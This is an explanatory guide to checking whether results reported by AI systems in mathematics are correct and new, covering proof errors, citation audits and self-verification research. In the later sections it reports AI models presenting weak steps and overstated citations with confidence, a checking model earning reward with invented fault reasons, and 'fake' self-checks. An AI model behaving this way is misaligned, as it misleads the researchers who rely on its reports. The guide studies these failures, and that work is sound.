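# How to judge whether a result found by an AI system is true and new

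## What has to be judged when a system reports a result

AI systems now report their own findings in mathematics and the sciences, and someone has to decide whether to believe them. A *result* is anything such a system presents as a finding: a pattern in data, a mathematical object, a program, a proof, or a claim about the physical world. For some years, results were mostly judged automatically. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the mathematical systems that appeared from about 2016 as searches through a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, with a program to check every candidate. Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can write a research-level argument in ordinary prose, but it doesn't come with a program to score it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, and about half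 were still unverified at the time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the papers now coming from AI companies almost impenetrable to humans.

### Weights and written arguments

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A user encodes a question as a list of numbers, and the network combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to produce a prediction. At first the predictions are useless. During training, a program compares each prediction with the known answer and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for thousands or millions of examples. Any regularity the trained network has learned exists only in the values of its weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

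*AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, by Yang-Hui He, describes training a simple learning algorithm on an endless string of 0s and 1s. The algorithm sees a window of 100 digits and has to predict the digit that comes next. It trains on about 100,000 windows labelled with the right answer, and is then tested on windows it has not seen. If the 1s mark every third number, accuracy soon reaches 100 per cent. If they mark the primes, it reaches about 80 per cent. If they mark the numbers with an odd count of prime factors, it is hard to find any algorithm that beats 50 per cent, the rate for guessing at random. Only 9,592 of the first 100,000 whole numbers are prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" is right about 90 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent for primes is therefore an achievement only if the samples held primes and non-primes in more equal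 numbers. The article suggests that the algorithm might have found some version of the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of crossing out multiples, but this remains a guess because the weights don't show what method it uses.

The same thing happens at research scale. Networks now predict certain topological invariants (numbers that help to classify geometric shapes) with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, but according to He, no one can extract a formula from them. Geordie Williamson, writing in The Conversation about his work with the AI company DeepMind, describes models that predicted Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, quantities he had studied for most of his career. The model had clearly detected something, "but we couldn't tell what". His group then looked inside it and found a clue that led to a conjecture people could write down. Colleagues used similar techniques to reach a theorem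 about knots.

A language model is also a trained network, and its weights are no easier to read, but its result is a text. A reader can check any line of a proof that seems doubtful, though there may be far too many lines to check them all. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and source code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer can check each step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

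A result that nobody can follow may be a pattern that was never stated or a very long proof, and the two have to be checked differently. An unstated pattern has no steps to read, so the main way to check it is to test its predictions on *held-out data*, meaning cases that the researchers kept out of training. A very long proof does give every step, and a person or a computer has to check them all.

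### Four kinds of result

How to check a result depends on what kind of result it is. A *predictive pattern* is a trained network or a statistical regularity that gives good answers. An *object or program* is something a reader can examine or run. For example, in August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which Liu describes as the smallest case still open. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A short program can check this one by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, regardless of how the matrix was found. A *proof* is a chain of steps from accepted premises to a stated conclusion. A *claim about the physical world*, such as that a certain compound slows the growth of a bacterium, needs to be tested in a laboratory.

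| Kind of result | Check that can settle it | What that check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive pattern | Predictions on held-out data | Whether the pattern continues outside the range tested, and why it works |
| Object or program | Direct computation: multiply it out, run it, score it | Whether a better one exists, and whether the score measures the right thing |
| Proof | A step-by-step check, by readers or by a proof assistant | Whether the theorem is the announced one, and whether the checking software has a bug |
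| Claim about the physical world | An experiment, repeated by other people | Whether the effect holds under other conditions, and whether the proposed cause is the real one |

"Settle" is too strong a word for some of these rows, because held-out data and experiments only add evidence. A computation on a matrix does settle the question. Even the row for proofs has exceptions. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a now-patched bug that let Lean mark a bogus proof of that theorem as checked.

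Results also change kind as people work on them. The knot theorem began as a pattern in a network's predictions, became a conjecture, and ended as a proof, and each stage needed a different check. An object can also serve as a proof, since a single explicit counterexample disproves a general conjecture, however it was found.

### Correct, as announced, and new

People who ask whether a result "holds up" may be asking whether it is correct, whether it matches what was announced, or whether it is new. The answers to these questions are independent, but people often mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all three.

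The examination of Alpöge's proof rightly treated whether the proof was valid and whether it proved the announced claim as separate questions. On validity, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the code, and that several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. To check the claim, the community wrote a file that isolates the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis as it stands in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. The second check can reveal problems even when the first finds none, as a Cambridge team found when it compared the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 with the accompanying paper.

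Whether a result is new depends on what others have already done, so checking the proof isn't enough to establish it. Early in 2026, AI systems produced proofs for several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu notes that one of these problems, number 397, was a question from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives some idea of how common this is. It describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures that a public database listed as open, and human experts then evaluated the output. Of the 13 conjectures the project counted as addressed, eight already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

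Sometimes the earlier work is unpublished, so a search of published papers would miss it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo hours after Alpöge's announcement. Masullo had written it without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before. Mathematicians are still working through the draft.

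Erdős problem 728 raises all three questions. A system called Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, so a machine could check its validity. But the problem was stated vaguely on the Erdős problems website, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant, so a valid proof could still have proved the wrong statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a contributor who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI was credited with solving found none this time. That is decent evidence that the result is new, though the search could have missed an earlier solution.

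### How much a check is worth

A *checker* is any person, program or model that judges whether a result is correct. Its *catch rate* is the share of flawed results that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct results that it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of the AI system's results that are correct before any checking.

Suppose a system reports 100 results, of which 60 are sound, and a checker has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

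| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed results | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound results | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 62 results that pass, 54 are sound, or 87 per cent. If the same checker is given results from a worse system, with only 10 sound results in 100, it passes 9 of those and 18 of the 90 flawed ones. Only a third of what passes is then sound, even though the checker is as good as before. A pass therefore means little to someone who does not know the base rate. Low base rates are plausible, since Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) write in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that most conjectures generated by AI are trivial, already known or false.

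Catch rates are hard to measure for real research, because doing so requires a set of papers whose errors are already known. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one case that Liu lists, twelve rounds of review with three strong AI systems found no error in a number-theory paper, but OSVerify, a checking agent from Liu's group, found one. OSVerify also found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. These are selected successes reported by one of the tool's developers, and the comparison gives no false-alarm rate. The number-theory case does show that a paper can pass a dozen AI reviews and still contain an error.

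### When checking is easier than finding

Judging a result is sometimes far easier than producing it. The standard example begins in 1644, when the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents *n* for which he claimed 2^*n* − 1 is prime. The list included 67. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but he did not find its factors, according to PrimePages' *193707721* (2005).

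Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, found them. He described the search in a paper that he read to the American Mathematical Society on 31 October 1903. As Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, explains, any factor has to leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608. With that and similar restrictions he sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers and found nothing. He then looked for a way to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, *a*² − *b*², because such a difference always splits into (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*). Further conditions on remainders led him to try values of *a* of the form 1,323,536,760*x* + 1,160,932,384, and *x* = 287 gave the answer:

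2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In the well-known story, Cole walked to the blackboard, did the multiplication without a word, and sat down to applause, having spent "three years of Sundays" on the search. Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers* traces the story to a single writer, Eric Temple Bell, whom historians tend to distrust. Whether or not the story is true, anyone who learned long multiplication can confirm the result in an afternoon at most, without trusting Cole or understanding his method. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit products and some careful addition.

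Lucas announced that his calculations pointed to both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 being composite. He was right about the first, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. His method did not produce factors that a reader could multiply to check the result, so the error could be found only by repeating the long calculation.

A result is quick to check when it includes its own evidence in a short form, but many results do not. Multiplying the two numbers shows only that they are factors, not that either is prime. A record-breaking construction proves that something exists but does not show whether a better one does. The evidence for a proof is the proof itself, which may run to millions of lines. A claim about a chemical reaction cannot be checked until the reaction has taken place, and Burtsev and colleagues give this as the reason automated discovery moves more slowly in laboratories, where people must mix reagents,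 culture cells and cope with noisy data.

Predictive patterns are perhaps the hardest results to judge, and Mersenne's list is an example. Corry reports that Mersenne apparently used the rule that, for a prime p, 2^p − 1 is prime if p is within 1 of a power of 2 or exactly 3 away from a power of 4. The rule gives the right answer for the first eighteen prime exponents, from 2 to 61, but fails at the nineteenth, 67.

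## The simple mistakes to look for first

Some errors in AI-generated results are as small as a misplaced minus sign, and a reader can often find them without following the whole argument. It makes sense to look for them first, because the search takes little effort and one such error can invalidate a paper. In October 2026, a single wrong sign invalidated three papers.

### The withdrawals of October 2026

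On 6 October OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. They fall into 372 families of related results, which OpenAI selected after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company also released summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used, but did not publish the prompts or name the model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

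The index alone ran to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check in Lean, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. About 42 per cent of the main results in the whole release came with a Lean proof, according to another Infobae article. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

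The first corrections came within 24 hours. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three, including one about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a topic in algebraic geometry. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, spelling out hypotheses and, in one case, replacing an outdated citation. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Scientific American credited experts.

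Notes that Liu published in November give the same counts of withdrawals and revisions. Infobae, citing The Conversation, reports that some of the corrected papers had contained faults that invalidated their conclusions, which sounds worse than OpenAI's description of the revisions. The eleven preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes come from the same release. Liu reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed those mistakes, that experts confirmed them, and that the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to turn out right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. These counts are minimums because nobody has read the whole release closely.

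### How one sign can bring down three papers

An error in one paper can invalidate later papers that rely on it. Suppose a paper derives the equation *x*² − 1 = 0 and concludes that a real number with some useful property exists. Two later papers build on that number. If the correct equation is *x*² + 1 = 0, no real number satisfies it. The later papers then establish nothing, even if each step follows from the one before, because the number they start from does not exist.

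Many other mistakes do less harm. If a paper claims that some quantity is at most 3*n* when the true limit is 5*n*, a later argument that only needs "at most some constant times *n*" still works.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that an error had spread through several manuscripts, and he expects people to find more. A reader can find such an error only by listing what a dependent paper relies on and checking those sources, not by rereading the paper itself. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) did this for 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous, and marked two of them as relying on other OpenAI papers for their main result.

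One of these manuscripts is a claimed proof that Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a rational solution. The argument depends on another OpenAI manuscript, about modularity at the prime 2, which in turn depends on an unrefereed paper from August 2026 by an outside mathematician. Neither OpenAI manuscript had a Lean proof when Xie looked. By contrast, the manuscript on the Hodge conjecture for a class of abelian varieties never cites the withdrawn papers, although its subject is close to theirs. Xie used an AI model for the first reading and did not verify the proofs, so the table is only a guide to where to look.

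### A true lemma with a wrong proof

Two months earlier OpenAI had released ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. A note from August 2026 reported a reversed condition in one of the collection's lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a theorem). The lemma was true as stated, but the printed proof did not prove it.

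One of the ten chapters is about parallel repetition, and a lemma from that field shows how a reversal can have this effect. Players play *n* rounds of a game at the same time, and *p* is their chance of winning every round. In the version of the lemma in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026), for any ε between 0 and 1 there is a small set *S* of at most log(1/*p*) / (−log(1 − ε)) rounds such that, given that the players have won all the rounds in *S*, their chance of winning any particular round is at least 1 − ε.

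The proof builds *S* one round at a time:

1. Start with *S* empty.
2. If some round has a chance of winning *below* 1 − ε, given wins in all the rounds already in *S*, add that round to *S*.
3. Repeat until no such round is left.

Each addition multiplies the chance of winning all of *S* by less than 1 − ε. That chance can't fall below *p*, because players who win every round also win all of *S*, so the procedure has to stop. With *p* = 1/100 and ε = 1/2, it adds at most six rounds, since a seventh would bring the chance below 1/128. When it stops, no round is below the threshold, as the lemma requires.

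Suppose the proof says "above" where it should say "below", and a game has a single round that the players win a quarter of the time. With ε = 1/2, the correct procedure adds the round to *S*, and the chance of winning the round, given a win in it, is 1. The reversed procedure adds nothing and stops with a chance of 1/4, although the lemma requires at least 1/2. A reader has to work through the steps of the proof with this example to find the error, because the lemma's statement is true and checking it alone will show nothing wrong.

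The Lean proofs that came with the ten results did not rule out errors in the printed text, which is a separate document. The misprint also matters because people who build on the text could copy the faulty procedure into new work. By October, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) was citing OpenAI's chapter on quantum parallel repetition.

### Kinds of simple mistake

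A wrong sign can change what sort of object a formula describes. The curves *y*² = *x*³ + *x*² − 3*x* + 1 and *y*² = *x*³ − *x*² − 3*x* + 1 differ in one sign, but only the curve with +*x*² has complex multiplication, a rare kind of extra symmetry. *Equivariant homomorphisms and Mordell–Weil groups of twists of Albanese varieties* (2026) corrects an earlier paper in which the argument for one case went wrong over these curves. Checking takes a few minutes. Every such curve has a *j*-invariant, a number computed from its coefficients. If the coefficients are rational and the curve has complex multiplication, the *j*-invariant must be an integer. It is 8,000 for the curve with +*x*² and 64,000/37 for the other.

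Wrong constants are usually easier to repair. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes translating a published proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean code. The printed theorem required a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, but a later step in the proof needs *k* to be at least 400*md*. The conclusion still held under the stricter condition. The theorem also omitted the condition that *k* be greater than zero. Authors tend to leave out conditions like this because they never had the excluded case in mind.

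Sometimes a proof is sound but answers an easier question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's September 2026 proof gives a flow that breaks down in finite time while an outside force acts on it. Liu points out that this is not the unforced problem, which he identifies with the million-dollar Millennium Prize question. Allowing a force gives more freedom, because one can choose the flow first and then calculate the force that would produce it. The force still has to meet the stated conditions, which takes work, as Xie notes about a related manuscript. Nobody has shown that the model misread the question, but someone who sees only "Navier–Stokes" in a headline could easily confuse the two problems.

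Checkers misread questions too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model acting as judge faulted three proofs for leaving out a case that appears in a longer proof by Heath. Two experts read the statement and found that it did not require that case.

A gap in a routine calculation is harder to find, because readers skip routine calculations. Xie flags a manuscript on the Kervaire invariant, a quantity from topology, with about 1,700 lines of such work. Several of its intermediate statements hold only "up to nonzero scalar", meaning that they leave a constant factor unspecified, and that factor may be negative. The manuscript then uses those statements in a test whose outcome depends on signs. Xie does not claim that the test fails, but the manuscript comes with no code for rerunning the calculation.

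The last kind of mistake is an invented reference, a citation to a paper that does not exist. The best figures come from biomedicine. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers and published the audit as a letter to The Lancet. Retraction Watch's digest of recent cases, *‘Give this paper a good review’*, summarises it.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
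|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests that these tools caused the rise but does not prove it. The audit also used AI to separate fabricated references from sloppily formatted ones. The average rates are still low, but an individual paper can be much worse. In an editorial by the editors of the Journal of Further and Higher Education, at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial.

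The audit could not detect a citation to a real paper that does not contain the cited result. According to Xie, OpenAI's manuscript on four-dimensional Kakeya sets credits a lemma to another OpenAI manuscript, although the lemma comes from a 2026 paper by other people. Checking only that the cited work exists would not catch this error.

### Why expert readers miss them

In early 2026, First Proof, a group of eleven mathematicians, gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove ten lemmas from the group's own unpublished work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The experts also found them hard to verify. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician in the group, said of one kind of error, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" (Howlett, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians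 struggle to foretell their own future*, 2026).

Abouzaid's remark helps to explain why good readers miss simple mistakes. Referees look hardest at the places where a competent author is likely to go wrong, such as a new idea or a delicate estimate, and trust the author with the rest. This is sensible with a human author, because someone who can handle the hard part has almost always mastered the easy part. But a language model can get the hard part right and then make a mistake that a referee wouldn't think to check for.

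One likely reason is that these models produce text in small pieces, and a plus and a minus can fit equally well in the same place. A central idea comes up many times in a proof, so a mistake in it tends to contradict something else on the page, whereas a sign may appear once and be carried forward. A longer proof also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To use invented numbers, if a proof has 5,000 places where a wrong symbol would matter, and the model gets each one right 99.99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is about 39 per cent.

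Some evidence suggests that such errors are often lapses rather than a lack of ability. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, experts confirmed 26 errors across three runs of a model. All 26 disappeared when the model proved those statements again under the same constraints. This is encouraging for repairing proofs, but the errors had to be found first.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Howlett a harsher account. He said models cite a result from the literature as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. He contrasted them with students, who at least aren't trying to make errors, and called the models "not very honest". This can happen without any intention to deceive. A model that has learned to write convincing proofs will write a weak step as confidently as a strong one, so a reader can't tell them apart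 by the prose.

The size of an error doesn't show how serious it is either. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open-source language models, notes that models confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both can involve only a couple of symbols. People have the same difficulty, and they have less and less time to deal with it as the number of papers grows. The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53 per cent more than in 2022.

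### Human papers have errors too

People, like AI systems, make small mistakes in theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains Lean versions of one theorem from each of 50 papers in one of the most selective journals in mathematics. AI models searched these versions for mismatches. In seven cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. In another eleven, the mistake was in the Lean version. The audit found no mathematically significant problems in the other 32.

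Seven in 50 is 14 per cent, while the 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first days were about 2 per cent of its release. The lower figure doesn't show that the AI papers are more reliable, because the Annals team examined every theorem in its sample, whereas OpenAI's 17 were only the ones that had come to light. The faults also differ. An extra assumption repairs the theorems from the Annals, but OpenAI withdrew three papers because their argument or construction had failed.

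The reply is weaker for invented references. In 2023 the Lancet audit found them in only one paper in 2,828, and the steep rise came after AI tools had spread. Another difference is that a human author can explain why a sign is negative, but according to Liu, OpenAI credited its manuscripts to the company, with no human authors. Human and AI-generated papers largely contain the same kinds of mistake, but a reader of a new AI-generated paper may well be the first person to look for them.

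### Cheap checks, in order

Most of these checks need only a pencil, a calculator and access to a library, and none requires judging whether the central idea works. If a check fails, it is best to find out why before going on, since the cause may be a harmless misprint or an error that invalidates the paper's main result.

1. Try small cases. Put in the smallest values for which the claim has any content, and follow them through each step of the proof as well as the statement. The one-round game above exposes the reversed condition in two lines. Small cases can refute a general claim but can't establish it: 2^(2^*n*) + 1 is prime for every *n* from 0 to 4, but for *n* = 5 it is divisible by 641.

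2. Try extreme cases. Set each quantity to zero, make each set empty, and turn each "at least" into "exactly". In the quantum complexity proof, *k* = 0 draws attention to the missing condition. Setting *k* to exactly *md*, the smallest value the printed theorem allows, leads to the step that needs 400 times as much.

3. Check units and signs. Every term in a sum has to have the same units. In the Navier–Stokes equations each term is an acceleration (after division by the density), so a term that works out as a velocity is wrong. In geometry, doubling every length does the same job, because every area must then grow fourfold. Units do not reveal a wrong sign or a wrong constant. For those, put actual numbers into both sides of every identity that matters, and make sure that lengths and probabilities don't come out negative.

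4. Open every cited theorem. Confirm that the paper exists, that it contains the theorem, and that the theorem is as strong as the proof needs. Then check that its conditions hold in the case at hand. Looking up the title alone would catch an invented reference but not the overstated ones that Litt describes.

5. List every dependency. Write down each result that the proof takes from work that nobody has refereed, including other papers from the same system, and then do the same for those papers. Look up the current version of each one, in case its authors have revised or withdrawn it. For Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, the list leads through a second OpenAI manuscript to an outside preprint from August 2026, and an error in either could undo the result.

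## Asking the system to check its own answer

If the quick checks find nothing, the easiest next step is to ask the system whether its result is correct. A *self-check* is a model's judgment of its own answer, made without new outside evidence. A common objection is that a system cannot decide whether its own output is correct. This objection may rest on a theorem of logic, a worry about training, or an observation about how often self-checks fail. The theorem has very little relevance, and the worry about training is justified for only some errors. Failure rates vary widely between models and between kinds of question, so they have to be measured.

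### What undecidability rules out

For some kinds of question, no general procedure always gives the right answer. Suppose a program called Decide could correctly report whether any statement about whole numbers is true. The claim that a particular program eventually stops can be rewritten as a statement about whole numbers, so Decide could also determine whether any given program stops. We could then write a program that runs Decide to find out whether it will itself stop, then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Decide's answer about this program would be wrong either way, so Decide can't exist. Alan Turing published an argument of this kind in 1936.

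The theorem is about a procedure that works for every statement, but checking a finished proof requires much less. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. For instance, one rule allows the line *q* if earlier lines are *p* and "if *p* then *q*". A program can check each line in turn and report whether the proof is valid. Lean builds mathematics up from axioms in this way, as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* explains.

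Undecidability limits the search for proofs. A program could generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one. It will eventually reach a proof if one exists, but otherwise it never stops, and someone watching can't tell whether to keep waiting. A system that publishes only proofs a checker has accepted can still be right about everything it publishes, bugs aside. This limit applies to all programs equally, so it gives no reason to trust an outside program more than the system itself.

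Language models write most of their proofs in prose, which has no fixed list of permitted steps. Someone has to translate such a proof faithfully into a formal language before a program can check it. Until then, a self-check relies on judgment, which can fail for reasons unrelated to undecidability.

### Slips and misconceptions

A model checks an answer with the same weights that produced it. If it learned something false in training, it will probably accept the resulting mistake when it checks. Other errors are slips that the model would not repeat. The 26 errors that disappeared when a model proved the same statements again were probably slips.

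Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and ten are slips and ten are misconceptions. If a self-check catches 90 per cent of slips but no misconceptions, it catches 45 per cent of the errors. A second self-check would raise that to 49.5 per cent, and further checks could never raise it above 50 per cent.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments that gave self-checks a poor reputation. The questions had known answers and included school math word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA). Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

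| Model and questions | First answer | With the answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise. The score can't fall under this method, because the model never revises a right answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model that learns its choice was wrong can try another option. Nobody has an answer key for an open problem, so only the last two columns are relevant to checking new results.

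GPT-4's score on the word problems could easily drop because it had few wrong answers to fix. It got 191 of the 200 questions right at the first attempt, so even if it had fixed all nine mistakes, changing 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain. After two rounds, it had 13 fewer right answers than at the start. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, started at 62 per cent on the word problems and fell to 43.5 or 58 per cent after one round, depending on how the request was worded.

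Extra attempts did help when the researchers used them differently. With GPT-3.5, a single answer to each word problem was right 76.7 per cent of the time, while the most common of nine separate answers was right 88.2 per cent of the time. When copies of the model debated, also using nine responses, the result was right 83 per cent of the time. A majority vote removes many random errors, because separate attempts seldom make the same one, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the attempts share.

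### Self-checks in newer models

These results are dated, since the models are from 2023. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of a range of models and let them continue. Every model corrected some of the errors, including models not advertised as trained to do so. But the planted errors still cut success rates by an average of 61.6 percentage points. That average excludes DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the only model whose success rate did not drop substantially.

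*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and nine sets of questions. Its main measure is the gain from checking, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60 per cent of a system's answers are right, and 87 per cent of those that pass a check are right, the gain is 27 percentage points. This estimates how much more often a user would end up with a right answer by asking for new answers until the checker accepts one.

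Self-checks gave the smallest gains. Checks by a model from the same family, such as a larger version from the same developer, gave slightly larger gains, and checks by a model from another family gave the largest. The models that were best at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When a different model did the checking, it accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the ones it was checking. These results are consistent with related models making similar mistakes.

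One less worrying reason that a separate check adds less with newer models is that they often check their work while they are still solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73 per cent from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1 or 2 per cent from two older families. Such a phrase does not prove that the model checked anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such checking was "fake", meaning that it had little effect on the final answer.

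Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A model can check a Sudoku grid against the rules, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. This is encouraging for mathematical results, although the tests used short answers, not long proofs.

Chen and colleagues tried to train models directly to check their own answers. They had three small models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, answer mathematics problems with known solutions, and a program marked the answers. The researchers then showed each model its own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and rewarded it for telling which were right. They did not reward the models for solving problems.

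Ordinary training on solving problems did not make the models better at checking their own answers, but training them to check did. It also made them about as good at solving problems as the ordinary training did. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 38.4 per cent on six sets of problems after training on checking, against 38.9 per cent after ordinary training, and its answers were about a quarter as long. The models trained to check also became better at judging another model's answers, though the best of them was right only 69.5 per cent of the time.

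The smallest model could also use its own checks to choose among 32 attempts at each problem. After the new training, this worked better than a plain majority vote on three of four problem sets. On one of them, a competition with only 30 problems, the score rose from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent because the model solved two problems instead of one. Without the training, self-checks made the choice worse on another set. It is not yet known whether the method works for much larger models or for subjects other than mathematics.

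### Generating, checking and revising

Self-checks do best when developers train a model for them and then let it use them many times. The clearest example is DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found at first that a model asked to prove something and assess the proof tended to call it correct, even where a separate checking model easily found faults. They dealt with this in stages:

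1. Experts scored a sample of proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The team trained a checking model to predict these scores.
2. That model could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The team therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and used its verdicts to train the first. The average quality of the fault reports, as judged by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
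3. The team then trained a proof-writing model to produce a proof together with an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76 per cent of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment made up 24 per cent.

With these weights, the model scores higher if it assesses its own proof honestly. A proof with a fatal error scores 0.24 if the model correctly identifies the error, and 0 if the model calls the proof perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix any errors before submitting the proof.

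For the hardest problems, the finished model works in a loop. It writes 64 proofs and assesses each one 64 times. It then rewrites the proofs with the best scores to address the reported faults, and assesses the new versions. The loop ends when a proof passes all 64 of its assessments, or after 16 rounds.

Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, where the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own attempt. These results are much better than those of 2023, and they show that a model can learn to judge its own proofs well enough to improve them.

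The developers also report that proofs improved steadily with each round of revision, but they measured this with their own checking model. A proof writer trained against a checker may have learned to get higher scores from it without writing better proofs, so the experts' grades are better evidence.

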